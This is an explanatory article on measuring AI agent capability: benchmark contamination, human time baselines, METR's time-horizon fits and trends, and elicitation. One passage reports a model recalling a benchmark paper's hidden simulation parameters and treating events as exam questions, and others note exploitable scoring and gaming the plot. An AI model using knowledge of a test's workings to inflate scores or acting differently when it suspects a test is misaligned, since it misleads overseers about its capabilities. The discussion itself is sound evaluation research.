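*Contamination* means that test material has reached a model's training data. The model may then pass by recalling a solution it could not have worked out on its own. Barnes expected that once a task became public, someone would post a solution online. METR therefore planned to withhold full details of some tasks and perhaps share them privately with researchers. It also wrote most of its 2024 tasks from scratch.

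Publishing a task lets outsiders repeat the test on other models and find its faults. For example, peralice describes the scoring of one task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public suite of command-line tasks, as exploitable. When a task is private, readers have to trust the evaluator. Tasks are also hard to keep private, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the task to that developer. The evaluator then needs an assurance that the developer won't train on it. It seems best to publish enough tasks for outsiders to judge their quality and to keep a private set to check the scores.

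A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for long strings of words from the task. This finds copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Outside evaluators rarely have the training data, so they look for indirect signs, such as whether the model can reproduce the second half of a task word for word when given the first. Task writers can also put a unique random string, called a canary, in every task file, which helps developers filter the files out. If a model can later produce the string, its training data probably included those files or something that quoted them.

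Evaluators can also change the names, numbers and other details of a task while keeping its difficulty the same. A sharp drop in the score suggests that the model had memorised the original. They can also compare a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training data was collected, although the newer tasks may be harder. None of these checks can prove that the training data did not contain a task's solution, because a model may have learned a solution without being able to recite it.

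Knowledge of how a test works can leak even if no answers do. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 had recalled the Vending-Bench paper during a run. The model wrote that the paper gave each product a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales. This accurately describes the customer simulation that Backlund and Petersson published. An agent could use this knowledge to calculate the most profitable price after trying only a few.

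Yet Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have cost it money, but the earlier Fable 5.1 also did poorly, with $5,422, so the model family may just be weak at this job. The usual searches for memorised solutions could easily miss a case like this, because the model had learned how the simulation worked and there was no solution to memorise.

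## How do human work times set the scale of difficulty?

Evaluators usually express the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A suite may include one task that takes a minute and another that takes two days, and a count of passes would treat them as equal. Human work times put both on one scale, in units that readers can understand without having seen the tasks.

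METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave an empirical reason for using human work time to measure difficulty. On a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, the time experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR thought this made sense because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

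The scale assumes that work which takes people longer is also harder for an AI system, but this can't be true of all work. A person might need a week to search a huge archive for a few facts, but an evaluator could split the archive among a hundred copies of a model. METR therefore counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially divided, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

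Even with this restriction, the match is imperfect. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to see how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

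Human work time also doesn't reflect task features that matter more to agents than to people. Agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on METR's own suite. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, METR has speculated that this is because MirrorCode's tasks have precise specifications that an agent can check its work against, and because AI companies may already be training models on similar tasks.

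### Whose time, and with what tools?

Whom an evaluator should time depends on the comparison they want to make. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) addresses human ability in general, and proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would be of little use for timing a task like training a classifier, which most adults couldn't do.

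METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically gets about four attempts, and the same program scores people and agents.

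Pay can undermine a request to work quickly. A flat hourly rate rewards slow work, and a fixed fee for each success encourages people to abandon tasks that look hard. An hourly rate with a bonus for finishing quickly reduces both problems, although it may encourage carelessness.

Professionals now work with AI themselves, which makes it harder to say what "the same tools" should mean. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a different set of tasks, notes that the human experts in RE-Bench could use language models, but takes as its own baseline a median AI researcher working without AI. AI help shortens the human time recorded for a task, so any model that can do the task appears less capable.

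The effect can be large. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This is one task in one pilot, but it suggests that a baseline with "AI allowed" could go out of date within a year. An evaluator who wants a stable scale has to keep the tools constant, and the simplest choice is to allow no AI, even though few professionals still work that way.

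### Averaging the successes

METR combines the successful times for a task by taking their geometric mean. For *n* times, this is the *n*th root of their product:

geometric mean = (*t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean of their times is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary mean is about 3.7 hours. The geometric mean suits working times because people differ by multiples. Someone who takes twice as long as usual exactly balances someone who takes half as long, and one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary mean.

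Suppose a fourth person gives up after 10 hours. METR's method drops that attempt, and the task still counts as 2.5 hours long. But this person would have needed more than 10 hours to succeed, and counting the attempt as even 10 hours would raise the geometric mean to about 3.6. Dropping failures therefore tends to make tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, especially hard tasks that only the best people finish. It also makes agents look weaker, because the tasks they complete count as less human work.

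Failed attempts are harder to interpret than this example suggests, because a person who submits a wrong answer after 20 minutes may have been close to the right one or may never have reached it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%.

The same reanalysis raises the possibility that stronger baseliners tended to get the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. That would compress the top of the scale and could hide some of the growth in AI ability. The reanalysis could not test for this without more data from METR.

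### How noisy are the times?

When nobody has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The share is far higher among tasks that take eight hours or more, where METR had measured times for only 5 of 31 in January 2026. The previous version of the task set had measured times for 6, so almost all the long tasks that METR added have only estimated times.

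In a March 2026 note, METR examined the accuracy of single baseline times and researchers' estimates. It used tasks that several people had completed to see how much individual times vary. To check the estimates, it used tasks whose length a researcher had guessed before anyone's successful time was known. About 80% of single baseline times were within a factor of roughly three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

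For a task that truly takes four hours, one person's time would usually fall between 1 hour 20 minutes and 12 hours, and an estimate between 1 and 16 hours. If people's times vary independently, using four successful attempts instead of one reduces the factor of three to its square root, about 1.7. Averaging can't reduce the error in a single estimate. For the hardest tasks, that error may be larger than METR's figure, because METR could check estimates only for tasks that somebody later completed.

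This noise inflates the longest estimates in particular. A suite might have 100 tasks that truly take 4 hours and 10 that truly take 16. If a tenth of the estimates are more than four times too high, 10 of the 4-hour tasks will appear to take over 16 hours, as will about half of the 16-hour tasks, or 5. Two-thirds of the tasks estimated at over 16 hours would then be 4-hour tasks. Real suites are less tidy, but the same thing happens whenever shorter tasks greatly outnumber very long ones.

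These errors in task length had little effect on results when models failed nearly all the long tasks, but they matter now that models pass many of those tasks. METR tried to estimate the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model in its results, with a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. In simulations, it added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to a suite with no error. This gave a horizon of about 7 hours 40 minutes. METR stressed how uncertain this estimate was, and could not rule out anything from no reduction to one of 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task over eight hours as exactly eight hours long, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

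Correcting for noise lowers the horizons of the strongest models, and correcting for failed attempts raises them. METR's note left out failed attempts, so it's unclear whether a full correction would raise or lower these horizons. The rate of progress is more certain. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, but leaves the growth rate unchanged.

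### Newcomers and insiders

The engineer who wrote a company's payment system might fix a bug in it in 20 minutes, but a freelancer hired that morning might take three hours, most of it spent reading code. The times in METR's suite are closer to the freelancer's. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or contractor could finish in two hours, and says its figures probably overestimate how long experts would take on equivalent work in their own jobs.

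METR keeps its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to people and agents, since neither knows the project beforehand. As a result, an agent that can do "eight-hour tasks" may not be able to replace a day's work by an experienced employee, who would get much more done in that time than a newcomer.

For safety, whether to compare an agent with a contractor or with someone who already knows the code depends on the threat model. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network is new to it, as a human intruder would be, so a contractor's time seems about right. An agent that takes over research at an AI company would replace people who have worked on the same code for years. Using a contractor's time makes that agent look closer to replacing them than it is.

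### What evaluators should report

The same figure of two hours can therefore describe different amounts of work, so readers need to know how an evaluator arrived at it. Published benchmarks often explain this poorly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed benchmark papers and found that 146 gave a human baseline and 305 did not. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of visual models, of which 49 had a human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people involved. Most of these tests measure accuracy, so working time matters less than it does in an autonomy evaluation, but a score from people with unlimited time is still hard to compare with other scores.

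*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, sets out what a developer should disclose about a human baseline:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them
- their results, and any differences between their test and the model's
- the conditions they worked under, including the resources they could use

Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. They should also offer another point of reference, such as expert judgments, and describe how they obtained it.

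This is a sensible minimum for autonomy evaluations too, but evaluators who use human working times should also publish the number of failed attempts, how they counted them, which AI tools people could use, and which task lengths are estimates. An outsider could not have made either of the corrections above from the final average alone.

### Tasks that take weeks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that stronger models would require longer tasks than the expanded suite contained. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a task that takes four weeks of full-time work come to 640 hours, or $64,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, and more if anyone fails. A commenter in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that the incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years, and expected the difficulty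 to grow exponentially.

METR's November 2026 update still added tasks with estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. If the new estimates are about as accurate as the old ones, a task listed at 100 hours could easily take 25 hours or 400. For the tasks with the longest estimates, the lower figures are more likely, for the reason given above.

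Language models can cheaply estimate how long tasks take people, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses such estimates instead of measured times. But evaluators can check the estimates only against tasks people have been timed on, and these are scarcest among long tasks, where estimates would be most useful. Evaluators can partly address this by timing people on a random sample of the long tasks and using the results to correct the estimates for the rest.

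One person's working time may also no longer measure difficulty at this length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that an hour of debugging can rarely be divided among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. Many very long projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work.

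Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully succeed. Projects benefit when the people involved understand the whole, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On that measure, a year of work that splits into fifty independent weeks counts as roughly a week, while a year of work on one difficult mathematical proof might still count as a year. Team time seems closer to what makes a long task hard, but it would be even more expensive to measure, and the result would depend on how well the team was run.

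## How do results on many tasks become one number?

A full METR evaluation produces about a thousand passes and failures, on tasks that take people from a second to more than a day. The simplest summary is the share of runs that succeeded, but this depends on the mix of tasks. Adding fifty easy tasks would raise every agent's score without any agent having improved. METR has tried two solutions to this problem, both of which use human working times to rank the tasks and give a result in hours.

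### Adding up the levels

METR's 2024 protocol sorts tasks into seven levels. Level 0 holds tasks that take a person one to four minutes, and each later level holds tasks four times as long as the one before, up to level 6, which covers 64 to 256 hours. An evaluator averages the tasks' success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages. The total, *L*, converts to a horizon *H* in hours:

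H = 4^L / 60

In the table below, the steady agent is one of METR's examples, and the erratic agent is a hypothetical one with the same total.

| Level | Human time | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0.3 |
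| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0.2 |
| *L* | | 3.34 | 3.34 |
| *H* | | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |

The sum is a reasonable summary, as a bar chart of the seven averages shows. If each bar is one unit wide, the sum is the total area of the bars. An agent that passed every task shorter than 1.7 hours and failed every longer one would have the same total area. *H* is therefore the length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones.

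The scheme also makes a suite easy to extend. If an evaluator adds more level 2 tasks, level 2 still contributes at most one point to *L*, so an agent's expected score stays the same. METR wanted this because developers could then keep the thresholds they had committed to. But when a level has few tasks, each one has a lot of weight. If level 6 has only two tasks, an agent that starts to pass one of them gains half a point of *L*, which doubles *H*.

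For safety, the more serious problem is that the sum hides detail. The steady agent never completes a task that takes people longer than 16 hours. The erratic agent fails 40% of the time on tasks that take people a few minutes, but completes a fifth of the tasks at the level METR illustrates with building a botnet. If an attacker loses little from failed attempts, the erratic agent is far more dangerous. METR asks evaluators to check that success rates fall as tasks get harder, and both agents would pass that check. Anyone who publishes *H* should publish the seven averages with it.

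### Fitting a curve

In 2025 METR replaced the levels with a smooth curve. METR models an agent's chance of success on a task as

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* describe the agent. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of success on a task where *t* equals *h*, which makes *h* its 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

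METR's software finds the *h* and *β* that make the agent's record of passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, dividing by the square root of the family's size. Otherwise, twenty variants of one puzzle would count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate *p*. Setting the formula equal to *p* and rearranging gives

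1/p − 1 = (t/h)^β

and solving for *t* gives

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, 1/p − 1 is a quarter. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours if *β* is 1 and 30 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 3 seconds |

These two agents have the same headline figure, but one is much more dependable on hour-long tasks. The last row also suggests why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. According to METR, measuring one would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks or a different choice of method could change the result.

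Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), put the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons at about two doublings, or a factor of four, which corresponds to a *β* of 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. That is a factor of about ten, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6.

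### What a time horizon does not mean

An eight-hour time horizon means that the agent should succeed at about half of tasks like those tested that take people eight hours, however long the agent itself runs. It doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all eight-hour jobs. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Most real jobs also need judgment that a scoring script can't check. In some fields the measure may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried it on video-understanding tasks, the time a task took people had little correlation with AI success.

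Even on METR's own tasks, a 50% chance of success reflects a mix of tasks the agent always passes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it sometimes passes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again is likely to help only with the mixed third.

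This variety matters more at higher success rates. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) separates two meanings of an 80% horizon. It can be the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and the agent passes the easy kind 99% of the time, the average kind 80% and the hard kind 20%. Its 80% horizon is one hour in the first sense, but its chance on a random one-hour task is 66%, so its horizon in the second sense must be shorter. Moss thinks METR's published figures are close to the first meaning and puts the difference between the two at about a factor of ten.

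Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon in the second sense, as an average over tasks of a given length. This seems the better definition for most purposes, because someone who gives an agent a new task rarely knows whether the task is unusually hard for its length. The choice matters much less at 50%, because the easy and hard tasks roughly cancel out.

### How much do repeated runs add?

An agent's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so eight attempts at each of 40 tasks give a less precise estimate of its success rate than 320 independent runs would. In the data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas a fitted logistic curve with independent runs would predict about 60%.

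The usual correction depends on the within-task correlation, *ρ*. This is 0 if two runs on one task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs per task,

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If *ρ* is 0.5, the 320 runs carry as much information as 320 ÷ 4.5, or about 71, independent runs. More runs on the same tasks would hardly help, because even a thousand attempts at each would be equivalent to fewer than 80 independent runs. The original 320 runs would be equivalent to 128 if they were spread over 80 tasks, with four runs each. In the GPT-5 example, *ρ* is about two-thirds if the agent has an even chance of succeeding on each of the mixed tasks, and the 320 runs would then be equivalent to only about 56. New tasks add much more information than new runs, but they take more work, because somebody has to write each one and time people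 on it.

METR computes its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates repeating the whole evaluation with different tasks. A program draws task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, and may draw the same one more than once. It then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits a new curve to the results to get a new horizon. It repeats this many times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the horizons.

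Adding more long tasks can narrow an interval considerably. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of about 21 hours. On METR's January 2026 suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which had about twice as many long tasks, its horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper limit of about 12 hours.

Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and a hard set of tasks would lower both models' scores. Two models may therefore differ in capability even if their intervals overlap.

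The intervals also leave out some sources of error. They don't account for uncertainty in human working times, and ErnestScribbler found that including it widened the intervals by 14%. They also don't account for errors in the shape of the curve or the kinds of work in the suite. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range of the original suite. Most of the six came from hacking contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about teaching its models to hack, and suggests that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests. Even if that guess about Anthropic is wrong, having only six tasks in a range can make a model's weakness in one subject look like a general inability to do long work.

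Under METR's 2024 protocol, if a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer should either rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below it or treat the model as above it. The calculation has to correct for early stopping, because an evaluator who keeps checking and stops at the first favourable result will sometimes stop because of luck. More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the runs. When most of the uncertainty comes from having too few tasks, the developer will have to add tasks or treat the model as above the threshold.

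### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results in February 2026, the model was close to the limit of what the suite could measure. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR analyses the same runs.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14.5 hours |
| After METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting | 12 hours |
| Corrected, with every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9 hours |
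| Corrected, with one slope shared by all models | just over 8 hours |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7.2 hours |

The mistake was a penalty on steep slopes in METR's fitting software. METR found that it made every curve a little too shallow. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so nearly all its results lie to the left of the point where its curve crosses 50%. A curve that is too shallow falls too slowly beyond those results and crosses 50% too far to the right. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

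In the third row, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by a quarter even though METR improved its record by removing failures on tasks that take a person only a few minutes. In the fitting method, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts about ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. The easy failures therefore produced a shallow curve, which leaves some chance of failure on easy tasks and pushes the 50% point outwards. With those failures removed, the curve could be much steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

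METR tried nearly a dozen other curves and methods. The reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the missing results. The curve with one slope for all models did best. On that evidence, about 8 hours is a better estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon than 12 hours. Noise in the human times probably inflates the estimate too, although counting people's failed attempts would raise it.

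About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%.

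A jump like that on public tasks could indicate contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The model was also unusually good at other optimisation tasks, and optimisation is what RE-Bench measures. METR concluded that the scores were probably legitimate and that a handful of tasks can have a very large effect. The private-only figure is therefore no more correct than the full one. Both estimate the same quantity using slightly different sets of tasks, and they differ by almost five hours.

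Cotra gives the 95% interval around the 12-hour figure as 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task. An interval this lopsided is typical of saturation, when the best systems pass so much of a suite that their scores no longer distinguish them. If a suite has plenty of tasks well beyond an agent's ability, the agent's failures on those tasks determine the right-hand side of the curve. Without those failures, small differences in results on the longest tasks have enormous effects on the estimate.

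Suppose an evaluator fits a curve with a slope of 0.6 to an agent's results on ten tasks of 16 hours each. The agent's horizon is 16 hours if it passes five tasks and about 66 hours if it passes seven. Two extra passes, perhaps from luck or a mistake in a task's estimated length, would roughly quadruple the horizon.

The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is twelve times the lower end. At the rate of progress METR measured from 2023 onwards, the best models would take about 16 months to improve by that factor. METR did no better with stronger models on the same suite, and it warned about measurements above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

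### Separating ability from time

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams. From a table of which students answered which questions correctly, these methods estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Applied to AI agents, the basic formula is

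log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where *p* is the chance that an agent passes a task, *α* is the agent's ability and *θ* is the task's difficulty. METR's curve is the special case in which *θ* is simply the logarithm of the human time.

Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty as the sum of a flexible function of human time, an effect for the task's family, and a remainder for the individual task. They also accounted for the similarity between repeated runs. With this approach, they found the nearly flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. They then tested their models on task families left out of the fitting. Both versions of their method predicted results better on average than METR's curve with a shared slope, on all 12 measures of accuracy. The advantage for any single AI system was usually too small to be sure of.

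The flat region mainly affects older systems. Six of the 26 systems had METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those six fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the two methods nearly agreed. An agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of every length. On METR's chart, that small improvement takes up as much space as a rise from 4 hours to 15 hours.

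Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. On this view, nobody can say whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially, because the answer depends on the units. This is right, but it doesn't apply to the narrower claim that the length of the tasks agents can do, measured by the time humans need for them, has grown exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian accept that finding, and their method could not have created it, because they don't use models' release dates to estimate horizons.

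One of their results could reconcile the two views. They plotted each system's estimated ability, *α*, without converting it into time, and rescaled it to fit METR's chart. The points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a more accurate record of general ability at these tasks than of literal minutes and hours. Epoch AI publishes an ability index based on similar statistics, with no link to human time. This lets it combine many different benchmarks, but readers can't tell what one more point on the index would allow an agent to do.

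### The trend since 2019

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. According to Ord, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, almost the same as the 212 days for the 50% horizon. If agents had a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length, one could therefore expect agents released about 14 months later to have an 80% chance on tasks of the same length.

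METR recalculated the trend in January 2026, when it released Time Horizon 1.1.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The revised trend reuses the old estimates for models from before 2023.) These differences in doubling time produce even larger differences in yearly growth. Horizons grow by a factor of about 3.6 in a year if they double every 196 days, and by a factor of about 17 if they double every 89 days.

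The new suite gave a faster trend because it lowered old models' estimates and raised recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had less effect. Changing the suite's tasks can clearly affect the doubling time, whereas errors in the human times barely affect it.

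Time horizons measured on other tasks differ in length but grow at a broadly similar rate. In February 2026, the horizons in *WeirdML Time Horizons* were almost four times as long as METR's, with a doubling time of about five months. The two sets of horizons are based on different tasks and different definitions of the human baseline, so neither is the true one.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from METR's enlarged suite, under a title ending in "getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the leading systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate amounts to tenfold growth in a year. It fits the older results reasonably well. METR estimated a horizon of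 about two hours for o3, which it tested in April 2025, so the leading value has risen about twentyfold in a year and a half, doubling about every four months.

This was faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

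A working month is roughly four times as long as a working week, so at the current rate a one-month horizon would come two doublings, or a little over seven months, after a one-week horizon. The 2025 paper predicted that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Extrapolating over two doublings is fairly modest, but longer extrapolations depend on the shape of the trend. Moss fitted several growth curves to METR's data from before February 2026 and could not tell from the data which was right. Steady exponential growth gave a central date of September 2028 for a one-month horizon, and an accelerating curve gave November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the same two curves gave July 2032 and December 2029.

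The longer tasks in the November suite should make results for the leading models less dependent on the shape of the curve, because agents still fail some of them. But nobody had checked how human time relates to difficulty for AI on tasks this long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship they found above 30 minutes will continue beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, so that agents that master 40-hour tasks soon master 200-hour ones, or steepen, so that progress measured in hours almost stops while agents keep improving. Their method could detect either change once several models of different strength have attempted enough of the long tasks.

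## How hard must evaluators push a model before a low score means anything?

A time horizon reflects what an agent achieved with the prompts, tools and budget that its evaluators gave it. If an agent completes a task without cheating or reciting a memorised answer, it clearly has the ability to do it. But an agent with that ability may still fail because of a confusing prompt, a broken browser or too few tokens, so a low score is evidence of safety only if the evaluators tried hard to raise it.

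Evaluators call this work *elicitation*. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, it can include carefully crafted prompts, external tools and more training. In 2024 AISI said it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

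### METR's procedure

METR (2024) set out a procedure in guidelines that accompanied its example protocol. Evaluators first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. They split their tasks into a development set for practice and a test set, which they hold back to avoid tailoring the agent to it. They run the agent on the development set, read the failed runs, fix the most important causes of failure and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or once they have dealt with the top five and new types keep appearing.

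Evaluators then run the agent on the test set and examine its failures there too. They handle each failure according to its cause.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would remove it on almost any task | The agent refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
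| Real: there is no obvious fix | The agent reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off: a fix for this task might cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and accept what remains |

An attentive person with no expertise in the subject can usually spot a spurious failure, and such failures tend to err in the same direction each time. An agent that always gives up with most of its budget unused has a bad habit that a little training may fix. But if it overestimates the resources some plans need and underestimates what others need, its judgment is poor, and METR counts that as a real failure.

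To decide whether evaluators have done enough, METR asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result on the test tasks. The evaluators only have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically. METR accepts that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one of them might well produce a large gain. Evaluators couldn't honestly declare much more, but this standard means a result can go out of date as soon as somebody finds a better method.

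The model's developer is the team most likely to have a better method than the evaluators do. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on this assurance without verifying it.

Evaluators who discount failures may credit an agent with abilities it lacks, a risk that METR acknowledges. Suppose an agent refuses in three of ten runs, succeeds in two and fails in five. Counting the refusals as successes gives a score of 50%. But the agent succeeded in only two of the seven runs it attempted, or 29%, and it would probably do about as well on the other three if it stopped refusing. Fixing the refusals and rerunning those three is slower but much more accurate.

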